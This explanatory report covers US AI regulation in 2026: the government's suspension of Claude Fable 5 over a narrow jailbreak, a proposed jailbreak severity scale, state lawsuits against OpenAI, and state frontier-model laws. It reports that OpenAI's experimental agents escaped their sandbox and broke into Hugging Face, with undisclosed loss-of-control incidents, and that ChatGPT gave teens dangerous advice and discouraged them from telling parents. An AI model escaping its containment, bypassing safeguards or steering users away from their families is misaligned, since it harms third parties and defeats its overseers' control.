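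Researchers can test herbs in the same way as other drugs. In a large government-funded trial published in 2002, St. John's wort did no better than a dummy pill against major depression. But an accepted antidepressant in the same trial did no better either, so the result was weak evidence against the herb. A trial may therefore not settle whether a herb or an ordinary drug works.

The critics are right that tradition and ingredients are no substitute for evidence, but that doesn't mean every product needs the same evidence. A stimulant sold for weight loss is much riskier than a multivitamin with a modest claim, and the case for consumer choice is much stronger for the multivitamin. The 1994 law mistakenly gives both the same exemption. The case for consumer choice is also weaker when buyers don't realise that nobody has checked the claim.

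The Council for Responsible Nutrition argues that the law already bans adulterated products and disease claims, so the FDA needs to enforce it better (McEvoy, 2026, *The American College of Physicians Proposes Modernizing DSHEA Framework*). This is a good answer for pills that secretly contain prescription drugs, but not for ephedra, which companies sold openly and legally for years. To enforce the law better, the FDA would also need to know what is on sale, and companies do not have to tell it. A bill introduced in the House in April 2026 would make them submit every product's label and ingredients. The Council supports the bill, but the Natural Products Association opposes even this requirement, calling it a potential "litigation trap".

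## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Claude Fable 5, a widely used AI model made by Anthropic, off the market over a security concern, although no federal law required AI models to pass a safety test. The model returned after nineteen days. Officials did not publish the standard it had failed or the one it later met.

### A voluntary review

On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The order deals mainly with cyberattacks. Trump gave several agencies sixty days to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies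 also had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The law firm King & Spalding writes that an earlier draft reportedly allowed ninety days, and that at least part of the evaluation will happen out of public view.

The order borrowed testing before release from drug law but left out the regulator's power to refuse approval. Trump wrote that nothing in that part of the order authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Covered models were those that deserved closer examination, but the order did not define a test result that should keep one off the market. When Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, the agencies still had most of their sixty days left.

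### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous.

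These safeguards were very important. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government reportedly relied on their report. According to Cai and Haslett's Politico article, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026), Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House on 11 June. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a request for feedback, according to a person familiar with the discussions. Senior officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

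On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign national without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everybody, though its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

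Export law was a poor fit for the problem. An American criminal could misuse a way past the safeguards as easily as a foreign one, yet the order would have left Americans' access alone if Anthropic had been able to tell them from foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to nearly every foreigner. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, since the user receives answers but never sees the model's code or internal numbers. The government might reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

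Officials used an existing power meant for a different problem, much as the FDA had used a labelling rule to recall Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937. Unlike the officials in 2026, however, the FDA could identify the poison.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, for users the government had vetted. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

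### The government's reasons

Lutnick's first letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Two days later a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Fox Business, 2026). In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk that a technology reaches the wrong people. He had decided that appropriate safeguards were now in place. Axios, which quotes the letter in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), could not establish how Anthropic had dealt with the concerns.

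Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest explanation to a House committee in July. Asked whether a phone call from Amazon had prompted the order, he answered that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the assessment was done elsewhere in the department, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

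The government gave reasons for the suspension in private letters, an anonymous briefing and a few sentences of testimony. It did not publish a technical assessment or say how much risk would have been acceptable.

This mattered more because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models after the company sought to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. A published assessment would have helped outsiders check the reasons for the order.

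### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic responded within hours. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the finding was narrow, that other public models could do the same things, and that withdrawing models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic used "narrow" to mean that the bypass, or "jailbreak", unlocked very little. The company sets its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. It said this jailbreak only got the model to answer requests within that margin. A universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

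The finding was a little more serious than Anthropic's first statement suggested. That statement, on 12 June, described only the discovery of minor, previously known software flaws. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's list of cyber risks, published in July, puts developing exploits in a high-risk category that Fable is supposed to refuse.

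The comparison with other models is stronger. Anthropic repeated the work with less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model tested found the same flaws and could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but an outsider with the Amazon report could repeat them.

More than 100 security experts also asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). This support was awkward for Anthropic, which publicly claimed that Mythos 5 was better at this than any other model.

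Anthropic warned of a halt to all new model releases because it assumed that any narrow jailbreak would be enough to ban a model, and it said every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to one. Officials never announced such a rule, so Anthropic had to guess at the standard it was arguing against. Officials may instead have feared that this jailbreak would lead to a worse one, or distrusted the company's response.

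### The terms of the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic said could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, the new classifier did little to hinder an attacker.

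The company also made four commitments:

- It will give the government early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Baran's (2026) *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick cited similar promises when he lifted the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. The president had disclaimed any plan for mandatory approval four weeks earlier, but Lutnick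 wrote on social media that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is the body Kessler named when members of Congress asked who had assessed the risk. If Anthropic reports the researchers' view correctly, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place on the day of the order.

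### Rating a safeguard failure

Anthropic complained that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak was. It began drafting a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in July published an early version that rates jailbreaks on four factors.

| Factor | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Experts can work much faster, with severe consequences if they misuse it |
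| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

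Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. A jailbreak that leads a model to the same flaw today is rated zero, because every scanner detects it.

By this rule, the finding that led to Fable's suspension would also score zero, provided that Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Anthropic was thus proposing a scale that would have settled its own dispute in its favor. However, Amazon, whose researchers made the finding, was helping to draft the scale, and others can challenge the reasoning. Anthropic promised to start fixing the most severe jailbreaks at once, but a severity score does not settle the government's hardest decision, which is when to withdraw a model.

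The idea has since spread. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks that considers capability gains, scope and ease of use, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

### Three tests of safety

Whether Fable was safe depends on which test officials meant to apply. Under an absolute test, a model is safe if its risk is below a fixed limit, regardless of what else is available. The strictest version requires that nobody ever get past the safeguards. Fable failed that version on 12 June and still failed it on 30 June, since even the known technique occasionally worked. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently pass it. The Supreme Court rejected a similar idea for medicines in the Laetrile case. A more practical absolute test would list particular kinds of help that no public model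 may give, such as help with attacking a power grid. The government's classified benchmarks might eventually support such a limit, but officials did not point to one in June.

Anthropic's main argument used a comparative test, which measures how much danger a model adds to what people can already get. The test is appealing because taking Fable away from an attacker who can switch to GPT-5.5 prevents little harm. In *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, Cody (2026) argues that this made the controls hard to sustain.

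But such a comparison is evidence of safety only if the baseline is known to be safe. Under the drug rules of 1969, a firm could compare its product with an older drug if the older drug was already known to work. No public standard had established that GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 was safe. If developers need only match their rivals, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them, and the risk can grow in small steps that each look acceptable. Rivals' safeguards vary a great deal. The research group FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), found that Fable 5's safeguards held under testing in July, while those of two competing models failed. Anthropic had added its new classifier by then, so the result is weaker evidence about the version the government stopped.

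The remaining test measures risk after safeguards, meaning what a determined attacker could get out of the whole system and with how much effort. This test suits Fable best, because Anthropic itself considered the underlying model too dangerous to release widely without protection. It could also explain why the verdict changed, since the safeguards were the part of the product that Anthropic altered. But the known alteration was small, and a good result may not last, since Anthropic expects that somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

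These tests can also be combined. For example, Anthropic said its safeguards made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models", which compares the risk remaining after safeguards with that of other models.

The public statements are at least as consistent with officials judging the company as with their judging the model. Officials complained that Anthropic had been reckless, and they lifted the controls after it promised to report problems and cooperate. The American Medical Association had likewise judged remedies largely by how their makers behaved. A cooperative developer is useful to a regulator because it reports problems early, but its promises do not show how much help an attacker can get from its model.

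### Acting before the evidence is in

Officials had good reasons to hurry. Anthropic had made Fable available to hundreds of millions of people and had warned about the underlying model's capabilities. The security researcher Peter Girnus said the company described its product "as a munition in every press release". Researchers had got past some of the safeguards within days. On 12 June nobody in government could be sure whether that gap was trivial or the start of a serious one, and reviewing the evidence with Anthropic took about two weeks.

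Waiting too long could also have done more harm than suspending Fable unnecessarily. Attackers might have damaged hospitals or banks, and many of the victims would never have used Fable. An unnecessary suspension would have made customers use an older model for a while, and Lutnick could reverse his order, as he later did.

Stopping did more harm than this suggests, because Mythos 5 was helping organisations find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. The security experts warned that taking such tools away without a good reason was dangerous. Even so, the argument supports a short emergency stop, though it does not explain why the government still had not published its assessment after the emergency ended.

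The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this its main criticism. It wrote of Fable and a delayed OpenAI model that "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release", or what would make them safe enough. This is slightly exaggerated, because Anthropic described the finding and the new classifier. But another developer could not tell from those descriptions whether its own model would pass.

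Cato opposes drug-style approval for AI, but it considered the White House's approach worse in some respects. An agency like the FDA has to tie its decisions to specific risks, give public reasons and allow appeals. In the Panalba case, for example, Upjohn lost, but it knew which evidence its antibiotic mixture lacked and could argue the matter in court. Anthropic had to negotiate in private over a letter that did not state the problem.

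Cato also called the voluntary scheme "a licensing system in disguise". Kessler came close to confirming this when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's order. A developer planning a release that summer could conclude that it should show its model to the government early and take officials' calls seriously, but it could not know what test result would be good enough.

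## Lawsuits over what AI companies say about safety

If officials can show that an AI company misled people about safety, they can act against it without deciding which models are safe. In 2026 ten American states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at least partly on this ground. Florida sued in June, eight more states in October and California in November. The states relied largely on consumer protection laws much older than chatbots.

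### What the Federal Trade Commission can ask for

In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). A subpoena demands information and does not mean the FTC has found a violation.

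The FTC is using its general power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It considers a statement deceptive if the statement is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove intent, so an AI company could not defend itself by saying it sincerely believed its claims, a defense tonic makers had under the Sherley Amendment.

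The FTC requires all advertisers, including sellers of homeopathic remedies, to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The Commission adopted this rule in 1972, in a case about Pfizer's advertisements for a sunburn remedy. If a developer advertised, without testing, that its chatbot never explains how to make poisons, the FTC could object even if nobody had yet obtained such an explanation.

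The amount of evidence that is reasonable depends partly on the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. AI researchers have not agreed on an equivalent of the clinical trial for testing the claim that a model is safe. The rule therefore works well against a company that tested nothing, but it helps a court much less when a company's tests were arguably too easy.

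### The eight states' suits

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits and used the same outside lawyers, and the complaints share long passages (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Filing separately let each state rely on its own consumer fraud law. Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members had introduced more than 150 bills, most of which had not received a committee vote (Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

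The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe without a sound basis, when they were harmful. They also dispute the claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". They say OpenAI led people to believe that it tested ChatGPT adequately, while it cut back on safety in pursuit of profit, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports.

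Much of the alleged harm concerns young people. The states say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and coached users to hurt themselves or others. Iowa cites a suit by parents who say their teenage son died after taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe. Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they have told it. The states also complain about OpenAI's autonomous agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, and Iowa brings a separate charge over their testing.

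The states accuse OpenAI of consumer fraud and of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. They want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, according to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The deception charge is easier to prove than the claim that ChatGPT causes suicides. Some of its many users would have harmed themselves anyway, so a list of tragedies does not show how many it caused. The newspaper reports of deaths from headache powders had the same weakness. But if a company has said that its chatbot does not give a certain kind of advice, one authentic transcript can prove the statement wrong. A broader claim, such as that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, is harder to test with transcripts, because a court would have to decide how many bad answers are too many.

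#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for different ages, including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect" (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). The company also said it wanted industry-wide rules, and that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. On average they spend less than fifteen minutes a day on it (CP24's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026)).

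Nobody can fairly expect a chatbot never to make a mistake. The averages help OpenAI less, because the states are mostly worried about a minority of vulnerable users whose conversations may be very different from the average. A company can also have better protections than its rivals and still overstate how well they work.

The timing of the alleged incidents may help OpenAI more, because all of them may have happened before August, when it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. Later improvements would not make an earlier statement true, though they could affect what a court orders OpenAI to change.

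Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also attacked a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that people should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers them, saying that attorneys general "refuse to accept that". Altman's general point is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the Laetrile case. But the FDA makes that trade-off for drugs, while Altman was defending one his own company had largely made for the public.

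### Which statements a court can check

Lawyers for the Florida Attorney General attribute OpenAI's rise to "a web of deceit". News From The States reports that their complaint opens with a screenshot of the words "Built with safety in mind", which OpenAI used to describe its parental controls. The phrase could be true of a dangerous product, because engineers can have safety in mind and still fail to make the product safe.

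Courts usually excuse vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, reasoning that no sensible buyer relies on it. Phrases such as "safe and beneficial AI" probably count as puffery. But context can turn praise into a factual claim. A parent who reads "Built with safety in mind" while setting up an account for a twelve-year-old may reasonably conclude that somebody has checked whether ChatGPT is suitable for children. Florida would then need evidence of what parents understood, and OpenAI would need evidence that the product was suitable.

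| Statement | Kind | What a court could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new classifier blocks a known technique more than 99 percent of the time | Testable claim | Whether the company ran such a test, and whether others get the same result |
| OpenAI tests its experimental models under constant oversight | Testable claim | Monitoring records, and how long problems went unnoticed |
| ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" | Partly testable | What customers took it to mean, and how often the answers are wrong |
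| "Built with safety in mind" | Vague praise | Little, unless customers read a factual promise into it |
| OpenAI will devote more of its computing power to safety research | Forecast | Whether the company meant to do so when it said so |

Testable claims can mislead too. "Our model passed this test" may be true, but customers will get the wrong idea if the company ran ten tests and mentions only the one its model passed. Upjohn likewise withheld unfavourable studies of Panalba. A court would have to see all the results to detect the omission.

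Forecasts and promises about the future are hard to call false, a problem that Johnson's lawyer exploited in the 1911 cancer-cure case. The states say that OpenAI never kept its pledge on computing power and that the pledge was one of several things that gave a false appearance of safety. But companies also break promises because their plans change. To show that the pledge was deceptive when OpenAI made it, the states would probably need internal documents showing that nobody intended to keep it, even where the law does not generally require proof of intent.

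These differences give companies a reason to be vague. A developer risks little by saying it "takes safety seriously", but a precise figure can be proved wrong. The states also use OpenAI's admissions about its agents against it, which may lead other companies to admit less. The sellers of Eckman's Alterative responded to the law in much the same way. A court can reduce this incentive by treating "safe" as a factual claim when customers plainly rely on it, but it cannot make a company publish figures it never mentioned.

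### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the way it tests its models. In July, the company's experimental agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". The allegation of endangering the public is separate from that of misleading it, and could succeed even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety.

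The charge of misleading people rests on fairly specific statements. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in sealed environments strong enough to hold them. He says it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A judge can compare these assurances with OpenAI's records without deciding what makes AI safe.

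Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). How damaging the gap is depends on what OpenAI counted as losing control and whether it had presented the public list as complete. Bonta complains that the company has refused to give him full details. In its August account of the break-in, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. It said it was adding monitoring and stricter isolation, and that its own customers' data had not been affected.

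In the charge of endangering people, Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from its models while experimenting with them, and that it knew its test environment had flaws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, so a practice can break it without being fraudulent. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, which matters because an escaped agent may harm people who run a hospital network or a website but have never used ChatGPT or read what OpenAI says about it.

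But here the court will have to decide how much protection was enough, a question that the charge of misleading people largely avoids. Bonta offers one possible standard by alleging that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. That standard could work for OpenAI, but it would be a poor one for the industry, because a company with weaker policies would find it easier to comply.

Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he proves, along with any profits from the violations and an order to end the danger. The total will depend on what the court counts as one violation.

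The eight October suits are mainly about what OpenAI told ChatGPT users, while California's is mainly about what OpenAI did in its own research. They overlap with California's because they also include nuisance claims and mention the rogue agents.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Two days after California sued OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers objected that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause development on its own. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

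Some signers were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. They could agree on the sentence partly because it did not say what a safe AI company would be. Anthropic gave some indication of its position later in November, when it responded to a separate report about employees who feared that its strongest models were too dangerous to release. It said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back (Axios, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). The second statement is a forecast, which is weaker than the commitments Anthropic had dropped.

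The signers were judging the company's plans, so good results for one of its products do not refute their judgment. Claude Fable 5's safeguards held up in FAR.AI's tests in July, but a company with excellent safeguards could still be racing to build something it cannot control. A court could check whether Anthropic dropped its pause commitments and whether it told customers and investors. It would probably treat "not a safe AI company" as an opinion, and if Anthropic advertised itself as "a safe AI company", it might well dismiss that as puffery.

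### Dangerous products, honestly described

A law against deception cannot stop a company from selling a dangerous product if the company says nothing false or misleading about it. A developer could release a model with a prominent warning that it may help people attack computer systems and that nobody has tested its safeguards. The warning would inform customers but would not protect the owners of the systems they attacked. The FDA faced a similar gap in the law with Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937.

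The FTC's power over unfair practices goes somewhat further, because it does not require a false statement. The Commission must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. It therefore has to weigh benefit against harm, much as a regulator does when deciding on a drug, but without the trials that a drug company has to provide. The Commission also usually acts on products already in use.

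Some of the October suits ask for an order that would apply much earlier, restricting OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless their "alignment with human values can be demonstrated", in the words of Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who granted this order would have to decide what counts as a demonstration, and proof that OpenAI's past advertising was false would not help with that.

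## State, European and White House rules for the most capable AI models

Consumer protection law cannot stop a developer from selling a dangerous model that it describes honestly. The European Union and three American states now have laws specifically for developers of frontier models that apply even if a company has misled nobody. These laws set out which developers they cover and what those developers must write, publish and report, but none sets a level of danger above which a model must stay off the market.

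### Who the state laws cover

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amendment replacing its text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The three laws share most of their wording, as a comparison of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amendment printed by the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows.

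All three use the same two thresholds. A general-purpose model is a "frontier model" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

Most of the duties fall on large developers. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about each frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clause in each law mentions only large developers. A company with revenues of $400 million could therefore release the most dangerous model in the world without publishing any safety tests. California's legislators acknowledged this gap, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need another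 law.

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will also make large developers register. A company may not operate a frontier model in either state until it has filed a list of its addresses, main owners and contacts and paid a share of the regulator's costs. Neither state makes this permission depend on anything about the model.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The states come closest to defining danger in their shared definition of "catastrophic risk". It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

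- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

These figures specify how large the harm must be but not how likely, and "material" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. The definition also leaves out harm that builds up case by case. The deaths described in the October lawsuits against OpenAI happened in separate conversations, so they would not count, however many there were.

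One exclusion in the state rules covers information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's answers by pointing to a competitor's. Anthropic made that kind of defence in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, when it showed that rival models could find the same software flaws.

Developers must report only a narrow set of incidents. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, developers must report a break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face only if the damage is catastrophic, or if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Regulators may therefore never hear of many near misses, which would be some of the most useful evidence about whether a developer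 can contain its models.

### Frameworks, reports and audits

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including cybersecurity, incident response and the use of outside assessors. The laws let the developer set its own thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it must explain how it sets them. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results, and list the model's intended uses. The developer only has to state these uses, whereas in drug law the intended use determines what a firm has to prove.

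| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

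Developers may black out trade secrets and security details. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This is stricter than the Sherley Amendment of 1912, under which a tonic maker who sincerely believed a false claim could escape liability. But a court can only call a safety claim unreasonable if it has some idea of what good evidence would look like.

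California has no routine way to find out whether a company follows its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly audits. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, these would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

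Illinois went ahead with audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as "safety audits of frontier AI models". But the Act requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and publication, and to assess the developer's internal controls. An auditor could do both without testing a model.

The Illinois rules make it harder for a developer to buy a favourable verdict. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid note-taking. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within thirty days of receiving it.

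New York came closest to a rule about safety itself, but the amended Act does not include it. The original bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The developer would have judged the risk, but an early text from the New York State Senate also required it to describe its tests in detail so that others could question them.

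### SB 1047 and computing power

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed a similar ban on releasing any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill defined covered models by the amount of computing power and money used to train them. Under a version analysed by the California State Assembly, a state body would have set the computing threshold from 2027, and the training would also have had to cost more than $100 million.

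Newsom objected in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

He was right that computing power is a poor measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability. A small model trained on virus genomes could be more useful to a bioterrorist than a huge chatbot. Developers can also give a small model some of a large one's abilities by training it on the large one's answers. Computing thresholds also don't account for safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model and so fall on the same side of any computing threshold, yet Anthropic considered only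 Fable safe enough for general release.

The main argument for the threshold is that it is cheap to apply. Engineers can estimate the training computation before they start. A common rule of thumb, from Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of word fragments in the training text. With a trillion parameters and 20 trillion fragments, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁶, just over the American threshold. With half as many parameters it is 0.6 × 10²⁶, and the model falls outside the law unless later training adds enough to take it over.

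Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and the result depends on the tester's skill. A developer that knows in advance it will be covered can plan its tests and hire people to run them. SB 53 tells officials reviewing the threshold to consider whether developers can know this in advance, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

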